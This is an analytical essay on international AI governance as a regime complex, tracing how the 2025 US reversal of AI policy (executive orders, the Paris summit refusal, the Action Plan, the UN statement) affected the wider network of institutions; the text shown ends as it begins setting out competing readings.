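# The 2025 United States AI policy reversal as a test of international AI governance

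## International AI governance before 2025 and how to tell whether it held

International AI governance consists of the treaties, laws, summits, standards bodies, government testing institutes and company promises through which states and firms try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. It has no central organization comparable to the World Trade Organization in trade. As governments took up the subject in the second half of the 2010s, they spread the work over many existing and new bodies. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 initiatives by international organizations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities.

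Until January 2025 the United States was the most important member of this arrangement. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main directive on AI safety. Over the following months his administration turned away from much of the international work that American officials had helped to set up. The remaining members may have kept that work going at a similar level. Alternatively, the arrangement may have lost whatever power it had to restrain the companies that build the most advanced systems, or it may never have had much of that power. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what existed just before the change and having some way to judge what came after.

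### Institutions without a hierarchy

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex. They use "regime" to mean a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures for one area of international relations, usually built around a treaty or an organization. Raustiala and Victor's 2004 paper *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* gave the standard definition of a regime complex: "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

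Their example was the ownership of plant genes. Suppose a company finds a useful gene in a rainforest flower and makes a medicine from it. The Convention on Biological Diversity covers how the company should share the benefits, while the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property sets minimum standards for the patent. If the plant is a crop, three more institutions are also involved: the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a convention on the rights of plant breeders, and an international network of research centers with its own gene banks. There is no agreed ranking among the five when their rules conflict, and a deal made in one forum does not automatically apply in another.

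Raustiala and Victor expected that, in such a structure, old rules would always shape new ones and governments would look for the forum that suited them best. They also expected the rules to contradict one another, because different officials would write them in different forums and on different timetables. Negotiators would cover the contradictions with broad wording whose meaning would become clear only when somebody put it into practice.

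AI governance before 2025 fits this description well. G20 leaders took their AI principles from a set adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies. As an example of broad wording, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, cite the principle that AI should be fair, which every G20 member supports. In the European Union, fairness means a ban on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognize ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

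A more familiar regime complex is the one for climate change. Keohane's lecture *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010) listed its parts: UN treaties, deals between pairs of countries such as Norway and Indonesia, development-bank funds, and possible rules for financial markets. Keohane and Victor (2011), in a paper of the same title, described the whole as "loosely-coupled". They thought it had advantages over any politically feasible comprehensive treaty, chiefly that it could adapt and that governments with very different interests could each do what they were willing to do. But they saw little reason to expect emissions to fall as fast as the widely discussed goals required. A regime complex, including one for AI, can therefore be durable and still fail at its main task.

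In the Belfer Center text, Keohane and Victor give six standards for judging a regime complex: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to follow), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (roughly, whether the rules keep up with what scientists know). A loosely coupled set of institutions does not necessarily meet any of them.

Polycentric governance is an older idea that came from the study of cities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" to describe American metropolitan areas, which contain dozens of formally independent local governments. Reformers at the time thought this arrangement was wasteful and wanted to merge the governments. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spent much of the 1970s testing their view by comparing police departments in Indianapolis and other cities. She found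 that small local forces often served residents at least as well as large ones. The small forces did their own patrolling and relied on larger units for services such as crime laboratories.

"Regime complex" describes a structure. The Ostroms' idea adds a claim about behavior, that independent centers of decision watch one another, learn, compete and adjust without a common superior. It also implies that the system can absorb the loss of a center if the others can take over its work. Police departments can extend their patrols when a small neighboring department closes, but they have no replacement if the crime laboratory they all share closes. Much of the disagreement about what happened to AI governance after January 2025 is about whether the United States was more like the department or the laboratory.

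Before the reversal, specialists already disagreed about how much to expect from a decentralized system. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* defended the scattered efforts as the best fit for a complex and fast-moving technology, and called attempts to consolidate them premature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also expected several institutions with different memberships, because the tasks differ so much. Roberts and colleagues likewise preferred strengthening the existing bodies to building a new central one, but they called what existed a "weak" regime complex in which most bodies worked in isolation. That isolation did no harm in some areas, since diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have little need to coordinate with engineers writing risk-management standards for businesses. It did more damage where several bodies were each drafting their own general AI principles.

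### The network on 20 January 2025

The AI regime complex, called "the network" from here on, is large. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith proposed measuring its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and assembled data for 2015 to 2024. Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg later coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) build on that mapping in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They summarize it as showing that the institutions have no hierarchy among them, are concentrated in Europe, and differ only slightly in what they do.

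The network's lack of hierarchy, concentration in Europe and weak division of labor all affected how well it could withstand a withdrawal. Without a hierarchy, nobody had the authority to reassign the American share of the work, though no single withdrawal could bring the structure down. Because the network was concentrated in Europe, many institutions could continue without American help, but they were at some distance from the companies that mattered most. When many bodies do similar work, losing one matters less, but the work that many of these bodies had in common was writing principles. A count of institutions gives an ethics guideline the same weight as a laboratory that can examine an unreleased model, and overlapping guidelines cannot replace the laboratory if it shuts.

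The table below describes ten parts of the network as they stood on the day of the reversal. The last column is a judgment based on the public record of who had signed, chaired, sponsored or hosted each one.

| Body or instrument | What it did | Did it bind? | What it relied on the US for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Common principles, which G20 leaders drew on for their own | No | Assent, since the OECD works by consensus |
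| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Guidance for national laws, with the backing of all 193 member states | No | Little: the US was outside UNESCO in 2021 and rejoined in 2023 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI | No | American companies, its main audience |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify; not yet in force | Reach beyond Europe: the US had signed but not ratified |
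| EU AI Act (2024) | Law on AI in the EU market, with duties starting in stages | Yes | Nothing for its legal force; American companies' compliance for much of its effect |
| AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) | Declarations on AI risk; a meeting place for governments and companies | No | Its signature, and the presence of its companies |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | Cooperation among government institutes that test AI models | No | The chair, the first meeting and a link to American developers |
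| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact (2024) | A forum open to all states; a plan for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | No | Sponsorship of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI |
| ISO and IEC standards | Technical standards for AI products and processes | Only where a law or contract requires them | Company experts, and the secretariat of the joint AI committee |
| Company commitments (White House 2023, Seoul 2024) | Promises to test models and manage severe risks | No | The home government of most signatories, which brokered the first set |

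Only two of the ten were binding law in the ordinary sense. Both were European, and one had not yet come into force. The others could still matter, because a voluntary standard can become a legal requirement or something serious companies feel they must follow, but their record was weak. Roberts and colleagues note that fewer than a quarter of the states behind UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO to carry it out, and that the rest faced no consequences. They also note that the digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it concluded that the partnership had failed to change the attitudes of the large technology companies that had helped to found it. Those companies had little incentive to write strict rules for themselves, because they had the least to gain from them.

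On paper, the United States was one participant among many in international AI governance. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen instruments and institutions by who leads them, how they admit members and how much formal machinery they have. They name the United States as the lead of only one, the network of testing institutes, which also has the narrowest membership of the fifteen, at 0.25 on a scale from closed club to universal. The network gets three points out of five for machinery (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership), compared with five for the EU AI Act and two for the summits. These scores are one team's judgments from public documents, with no formal check on whether other coders would agree, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is harder to dismiss.

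### Why the United States counted for more than any other member

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The United States carried weight in AI governance because, in January 2025, it was home to most frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and to most of the computing power they needed. Tallberg and colleagues had described AI development as the business of a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe. Even fewer companies were developing frontier models, and Europe had only a small part in that work. The United States also had some control over other countries' access to computing power through its export controls on advanced chips, which it had introduced to slow China's AI development.

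A rule written abroad could reach an American AI company in three ways. The company might want to sell in a market where the rule is law, as with the EU AI Act; scholars call the wider influence of European law on companies' behavior the Brussels effect. The company might have promised to follow the rule and be embarrassed to break that promise. Or the American government might require it to comply. Only an American requirement would work on a company willing to give up the foreign market or accept the embarrassment, and only the American government could demand information about a model still being trained in an American data center. The government had begun to use that power under Executive Order 14110.

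This argument concerns the potential of the United States to restrain its developers and does not show that it was doing so before 2025. Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models, and the government had obtained most of what it got from companies by agreement.

American membership also weakened international AI governance in some ways. Roberts and colleagues describe a three-way split in which the EU favored new regulation, the United States took a more hands-off approach and China mixed industry self-discipline with targeted rules. Even within the G7, they report, governments disagreed about what kind of instrument to develop and agreed on high-level measures that had limited success. The United States also saw itself as the leader of like-minded countries against China, which made cooperation between the two harder. The remaining members could conceivably agree on more without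 the most reluctant regulator among them, but most of the companies concerned would be based elsewhere. A US departure would also rule out a deal among China, the EU and the United States, which Roberts and colleagues thought might be enough to mitigate the key risks because the capacity to develop and regulate AI was so concentrated.

Some theorists go further and argue that international cooperation in general needs one dominant state to supply and enforce it, a view known as hegemonic stability theory. The narrower point about territory does not depend on this theory being right.

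### Five tests

Keohane and Victor's six standards suit a regime complex that is operating normally. Five narrower tests are more useful for one that has just lost the cooperation of its most influential member, and together they can distinguish the possible outcomes.

The first is whether the network's functions continued. Before 2025, its work had begun to include examining new models before release and developing shared methods for doing so. Absorption means that the remaining members kept doing this work at a similar level. The evidence therefore has to show which models the testers examined, how early, how thoroughly and with what access. Meetings are poor evidence, since an organization can keep holding them for years after it has stopped doing anything else.

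The second test is whether other governments kept their rules. A legislature can keep a law but postpone its duties or narrow its scope, so the law's content and timetable matter as much as its existence. If governments weakened their rules because Washington had changed course, those rules had depended on American example or on the absence of American pressure.

Third, governance needs a leader to convene the meetings, draft the texts and pay the staff. If a state offered to fill the gap, the better evidence that it had done so would be that other governments contributed money and signed its agreements, and that frontier developers took part. An announcement, a new chair or a new headquarters proves little. The new leader would also have to lead the same work. An organization that spreads access to AI in poorer countries may be valuable, but it does not replace one that tests frontier models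 for dangerous abilities.

The fourth test, whether developers changed their conduct, matters most because much of the network was meant to affect that conduct. Restraint here means that a developer takes on a burden or gives up profit because of a rule, a commitment or outside scrutiny. Publishing a safety policy takes almost no sacrifice, while holding back a finished model for a month takes a large one, as may giving outside testers the access they need to find embarrassing faults. The reason for the sacrifice matters as much as its size, so a company that delays a release because it is short of chips is not showing restraint. The test also needs a 2024 baseline, because if developers showed little restraint that year, its absence in 2025 is not a loss.

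The last question is whether the United States came back, and why. If it returned because allies pressed it to, or because American officials found they needed other members' testing work, that would be evidence that the network had some influence. A return prompted by a frightening incident or a shift in domestic politics would be much weaker evidence of that.

The five tests can give different results. Testing institutes could work as hard as before while developers increasingly ignored their findings, in which case the network would pass the first test and fail the fourth. Combining the results into a single score would therefore be a mistake.

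### The missing comparison

All five tests are limited because nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone if the United States had kept its earlier policy. Comparing the periods before and after the reversal is a poor substitute, because much else was changing. Models were improving quickly, and competition among companies and between the United States and China was intensifying. European governments were worried about economic growth, and companies were lobbying against rules they had long opposed. If a government postponed an AI law in the middle of 2025, the postponement alone would not show whether it acted because Washington threatened tariffs, because technical standards were late, or because its own industry had persuaded it after years of argument.

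A decision that a government took before the reversal cannot be an effect of it, and a decline already under way in 2024 needs another explanation for at least its beginning. But 20 January 2025 is not a clean cut-off, because governments had reason to expect the reversal before then. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the executive order, and Trump won the election in early November. When the testing institutes held their founding meeting in San Francisco later that month, the members already knew that he would soon lead the United States, which chaired the group. Anything from the second half of 2024 may therefore include some anticipation.

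The reasons officials give for a decision, whether they cite American policy or something unrelated, are also evidence of why they made it, but officials have motives for the explanations they choose. A minister who gave way to American pressure will probably prefer to talk about simplification, while one who wanted to weaken a rule all along may use American competition as an excuse. Reasons are more believable when the official had already given them before the reversal, when they embarrass the person giving them, or when people on opposite sides of a dispute both accept them.

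The last column of the table, which shows how much each body relied on the United States, can help test whether the US policy reversal caused the damage. If it did, the damage should be worst in the testing institutes and the company commitments, which relied on the United States most, and slight in UNESCO's recommendation, which never relied on it much. A similar decline everywhere would suggest a shared cause, such as commercial competition. Ten bodies are too few for statistical analysis, and the column rests on judgment, so the pattern can make one explanation more likely than another but cannot prove it.

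## What the United States changed in 2025

The United States reversed its AI policy in five main steps between January and September 2025: two executive orders, a refusal to sign a summit declaration, a national strategy, and a speech to the United Nations Security Council. The executive orders had legal force. The other three steps set out policy that allies and companies had good reason to take seriously, but they did not by themselves create or cancel anyone's duties.

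Even the executive orders had a fairly narrow reach. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can bind private companies only if Congress has already passed a law giving the president some power over them, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. How much the United States gave up in January 2025 depends on what the earlier order had required and how much of it officials had carried out.

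### The reporting duty before 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its more than one hundred pages concerned how federal agencies should study and use AI. Section 4.2 was the most relevant to frontier developers (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce ninety days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

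Companies had to report on three things:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the holders protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on red-team tests, companies had to include whatever they had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself.

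A model's abilities are hard to predict before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster running continuously would reach the main model threshold in less than twelve days.

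Section 4.2 required only disclosure. It gave Commerce no power to forbid a training run, set a safety standard that models had to meet, or delay a release.

Biden's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defense. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that governments had used section 705 mostly for one-time surveys of individual industries, including the AI industry in 1994. Biden's order used it to require continuous reporting. Several prominent Republicans called this unlawful, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the act was an emergency law that should not be used to regulate software in peacetime.

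Bullock thought the objection was reasonable as policy but weak as law. The act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and homeland security, and it doesn't rule out an indefinite survey. He also pointed out that the companies best placed to sue did not seem to want to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and for more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the government to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

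Commerce used the power once before Biden left office. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. A White House fact sheet from that month, archived by The American Presidency Project, describes this as compelling developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

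Regular reporting required a regulation, which BIS proposed in September 2024. Under the draft (Federal Register, 2024), any American company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would have to notify the bureau by email each quarter. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have thirty days to answer. The questions had to cover the topics listed in the draft but could also cover others. Bullock notes that companies could have faced civil or criminal penalties for failing to comply.

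The burden would have been light. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. Split equally among fifteen companies, that would have been about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, while the information the government would have received, including up to six months' notice of large runs, might have been quite valuable.

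The rule never took effect. BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024, and the Biden administration left office three months later without publishing a final version. The rule might have covered few companies at first. In September 2024, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, and wrote that the lowest computing threshold in the order exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". By outside estimates, the first publicly released model clearly above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, about four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Companies may have reported plans for runs of that size in the January 2024 survey, but their answers are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot check.

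The 2024 baseline was low by the previous section's standard of restraint. The United States had a survey, a draft rule and a threshold that the industry was about to cross.

### The orders of 20 and 23 January

Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The new order revokes 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The AI order is fifty-ninth on the list, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The document's stated aims are to end diversity programs, "climate extremism", inflationary policies and lax border control. It gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

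Section 4.2 ended that day, along with the instruction to write a reporting rule. A general freeze on new regulations, issued the same day, stopped the draft rule in any case.

The government kept its power to demand the information, because that power came from Congress. Biden's order had told Commerce to use section 705, but Commerce held its authority under a separate 2012 order, Executive Order 13603, which is not on the list of revocations. The January orders would not have prevented the Trump administration from sending frontier developers a new mandatory survey the following week.

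The same was true of the order's provisions on cloud computing. Biden had told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained large models on their machines. Commerce published a draft in January 2024 and never finished it. The provisions were based on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that the emergency remained in effect.

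On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set out the policy that the revocation had lacked. The order made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving the policy, and the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

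Revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Section 5 therefore required the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under that order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", any action the advisers found to be inconsistent with the policy of dominance or an obstacle to it. If that took time, agencies were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

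The reviewers had wide discretion because "dominance" is not a precise test. An official could argue that testing models for dangerous abilities helped American companies win customers or that it slowed them down. The order set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results, so the main evidence of what the reviewers kept is what agencies did afterwards.

*Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* was an early attempt to work out what those actions changed. Its author, Robusto, worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), so he had some reason to stress what might survive. But he was right about the institute's legal basis. Commerce had set it up inside NIST under the department's own longstanding authority, so revoking Biden's order did not close it.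 Many people had assumed that the order created the institute, which Commerce announced one day after Biden signed the order. Commerce renamed the institute in June 2025 and changed its mission.

Robusto concluded that the revocation signaled a major shift but had a limited immediate impact, and events over the rest of the year mostly bear him out:

- The National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, kept running.
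- The budget office replaced its two memoranda in April. The new versions pushed agencies to adopt AI faster, but they still required testing and an impact assessment before an agency used AI in decisions with serious consequences for people.
- Finished documents, such as NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, stayed available to anyone who wanted to use them.

In 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes some tasks that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls similar to those in Biden's order.

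Export controls on advanced AI chips also continued. In May 2025, the Department of Commerce dropped a sweeping licensing system that Biden had issued in his last week in office, but it strengthened other chip controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that the rules that predated the system remained in force.

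### The Paris summit

The January orders concerned the federal government's own work. Three weeks later, the administration made its case to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and India co-hosted the summit, the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. France had already moved the agenda away from extreme risks toward investment, jobs and the public interest.

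Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarizes his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and making sure AI helped workers. With the first, Vance was inviting other countries to buy American AI. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes him as wanting the United States to be "the partner of choice". He also warned governments against tying themselves to authoritarian suppliers, by which he clearly meant China.

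Vance made two arguments against regulation. The first was that heavy rules could kill an industry "just as it's taking off". He thought the countries that built power plants and chip factories would win, and The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that no one would win "by hand-wringing about safety". The second was that regulation can favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance departments when new competitors often cannot. When a dominant firm asks for safety rules, Vance argued, governments should consider whether the rules will protect the public or the firm.

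The worry about dominant firms has a long history in economics, and people who favor strict AI rules often share it. It is a stronger argument against some rules than others. For example, a duty that begins at 10^26 operations applies only to companies rich enough to train such a model, and BIS had expected every company above its thresholds to be a "well-resourced" technology company. Vance also acknowledged that not every safety concern was baseless, but he did not say which ones the administration took seriously. The Action Plan, five months later, was much more specific.

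The declaration that the other leaders signed was called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text with a list of signatories. Its priorities were to:

- widen access to AI
- keep AI open, safe and trustworthy
- encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration
- protect workers
- make AI environmentally sustainable
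- coordinate international governance.

The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI projects, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed that they would start two UN projects agreed in 2024, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it.

The statement had one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commended the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They did not promise to test frontier models, share the results or hold companies to anything. Signing would have placed almost no legal obligations on the United States, and refusing to sign did not release it from any it already had. The United States also did not withdraw its signatures from the 2023 and 2024 declarations.

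Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives the same number of countries, while Climate Action counted 61, possibly because a few signed later. China, India, Japan, Canada, South Korea and all 27 EU member states signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

Eight of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes signed in Paris. The two that refused matter disproportionately because their institutes had the closest working relations with frontier developers.

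The British and American governments had different reasons for not signing the declaration. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions that AI raised for national security. Britain had put those questions at the center of the first summit. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit as the declaration.

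Vance's speech is the main evidence of the American reasons for refusing to sign, though it did not go through the declaration line by line. The speech makes it fairly clear that the administration disliked the whole direction of the text, including the interest in new international processes. The title may also have been a simpler obstacle. It contained the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and the president had just signed an order denouncing diversity programs and climate policy, so it is hard to see how his vice president could have signed the declaration, whatever he thought about AI.

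British officials denied that they were following the American lead. Their stated reason is believable because it matches what Britain had argued since 2023, before anyone knew who would win the American election. But the British government was also trying hard to avoid tariffs and a quarrel with Trump, and complaining about vagueness was a convenient way not to isolate him. Both motives could have been at work. If the stated reason was the main one, the Paris refusals should not count as two countries jointly turning away from AI safety, since Britain was asking for more attention to dangerous uses.

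### The AI Action Plan

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Executive Order 14179 had called for, on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than ninety actions by federal agencies, grouped into three pillars. The first, on innovation, is mostly about removing rules and speeding up the use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies, denying advanced chips to adversaries, and dealing with the most serious risks.

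The plan has no legal force, and agencies needed further orders, budgets or regulations to carry it out. Trump signed three executive orders the same day. They were meant to speed up permits for data centers, promote the export of complete American AI systems, and stop federal agencies from buying language models that the administration considered ideologically biased. The third order uses government purchasing as a form of regulation. It sets conditions on what suppliers' AI systems can say, even though the administration had objected to governments shaping what such systems say.

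The plan's first pillar is hostile to regulation throughout. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Agencies were to find and remove federal rules that hindered AI, and the Federal Trade Commission was to check whether investigations begun under Biden burdened innovation. The plan also discouraged state laws by suggesting that federal funding should take a state's AI rules into account. This approach led in December to Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use.

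The plan's third pillar also criticizes international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, several of which appear in the previous section's table of the network. It says that too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have given Chinese companies a chance to shape standards for surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence, and does not call for the United States to leave them.

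The same document contains a fairly detailed program on frontier risk. It accepts that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. It argues for finding these dangers early on competitive grounds, because American models are ahead and the dangers found in them show what adversaries will soon have. It makes three sets of recommendations in response.

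The former US AISI, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies expert in weapons and cyberattacks. It was also to examine Chinese models for security flaws and signs of Communist Party censorship. A separate passage in the first pillar recommends research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, which had long been central to AI safety research.

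Trump's Action Plan was stricter on biosecurity than Biden's order had been. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA by mail, and a person trying to build a dangerous virus might do the same. Biden's order had called for a framework to encourage suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Action Plan recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen properly, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' word. It also called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, who might otherwise try one company after another.

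**Incident response.** The plan called for federal agencies to prepare for AI system failures and attacks on AI systems. The cybersecurity agency CISA was to add AI to its emergency playbooks, CAISI was to help develop standards for response teams, and the Department of Homeland Security was to set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats.

These passages are probably in part remnants of the old program that officials saved by giving them a new justification. Presenting model testing as a matter of national security made it acceptable to an administration that had mocked talk of safety. But the new justification also changes the scope of the work. Under Biden, the institute's interests had included AI's effects on society at large. National security covers weapons, hacking and foreign adversaries, and leaves out most of the harms that the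 OECD's and UNESCO's principles address.

The largest legal difference from Biden's order is how the government would get its information. Section 4.2 of that order relied on compulsion, although Commerce used it only once. The plan relied on partnership, so a developer could refuse to show CAISI a model, or show it late, without breaking any rule. This changed little for testing, because US AISI had also tested models by agreement with their developers in 2024, but the plan had no fallback if a developer refused.

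### The statement at the United Nations

On 24 September 2025 the UN Security Council held a high-level debate on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. He said the country "totally reject[s] all efforts by international bodies" to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. He argued that good outcomes would come from independent nations working together, and that international bureaucracy would hinder them.

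Nobody at the UN was close to setting up the centralized control of AI that Kratsios opposed. The projects then under way were the scientific panel and the global dialogue, whose terms the General Assembly had approved in August. The panel was to consist of forty experts who would summarize research, and the dialogue was to be an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither could make rules or inspect companies, so Kratsios could have accepted both and still opposed centralized control.

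Still, his statement was a marked change from the year before. The United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and that September it had joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, which provided for both projects. By September 2025 it was publicly opposing the idea behind them. It had also announced in July that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, but its complaints were mostly about the organization's cultural politics and treatment of Israel, and had little to do with AI.

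The administration still supported some international cooperation. One day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. The convention has never had a way to check whether its members comply, so a working system would have considerably extended international oversight. Trump gave no details, but the proposal fits the Action Plan. The administration was willing to work with other countries on weapons and security, preferably under its own leadership, but opposed general international bodies that might tell American companies how to build AI.

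### Commitments in January and December 2025

In the table below, "ended" means the government dropped the commitment or gave notice of leaving. "Kept" means the commitment stayed in force, or the United States remained a party, even if officials no longer did much to support it. "Redirected" means the work continued with a different purpose or emphasis.

| Commitment held in January 2025 | Legal basis | Status in December 2025 |
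|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report on models above 10^26 operations | Executive order and draft rule; one mandatory survey in 2024 | **Ended** on 20 January |
| Power to demand information from AI companies | Defense Production Act | **Kept**, with no regular reporting under it |
| Plan for cloud companies to report foreign training runs | Executive order and draft rule, under a national emergency | **Ended** as an instruction; the emergency itself continued |
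| Government testing of frontier models | Commerce Department authority; agreements with developers | **Redirected** toward national security and competition with China |
| Safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI | Budget office memoranda | **Redirected** in April toward faster adoption, with testing still required for high-impact uses |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Federal framework, with conditions on research funding | **Redirected**: the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement |
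| National AI Research Resource pilot | Executive order; National Science Foundation program | **Kept** |
| Controls on exports of advanced chips | Export control law and regulations | **Kept**, without the Diffusion Rule |
| Support for leaders' declarations at AI summits | Political statements | **Ended** in Paris; earlier signatures stood |
| Membership of the testing institutes' network | Voluntary mission statement | **Redirected**: still a member of a group that removed "safety" from its name in December |
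| OECD AI Principles and G7 Hiroshima Process | Political commitments | **Kept**, despite the plan's criticism of both bodies |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signature without ratification | **Kept**, still unratified |
| Support for the UN panel and global dialogue | Consensus on the Global Digital Compact | **Ended** in practice, with open opposition to global governance of AI |
| Membership of UNESCO | Membership of a UN agency | **Ended** by notice in July, with effect from the end of 2026 |

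## Three readings of the reversal

People who agree on what the United States ended, kept and redirected in 2025 still disagree about how much the changes mattered. Some think the rest of the network absorbed the loss. Others think the institutions survived but lost their power to restrain the companies that build frontier models. The Trump administration and some of its critics argue, for opposite reasons, that the world lost very little.

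Few writers accept any of these readings in full. Most defend one or two of the claims a reading depends on, often while arguing about something else, such as whether the world should have one AI agency or many. For example, a writer can believe that the network is resilient without believing that it coped with the American withdrawal.

### The network absorbed the loss

In its strongest form, the case for absorption has four premises:

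1. Many bodies in the network do similar work, so most functions have more than one supplier.
2. No single exit can switch off a system that has no center, because the other members can work around the gap.
3. American companies want to sell abroad, so rules tied to foreign markets still reach them.
4. After January 2025, the remaining members did in fact keep the work going at a similar level.

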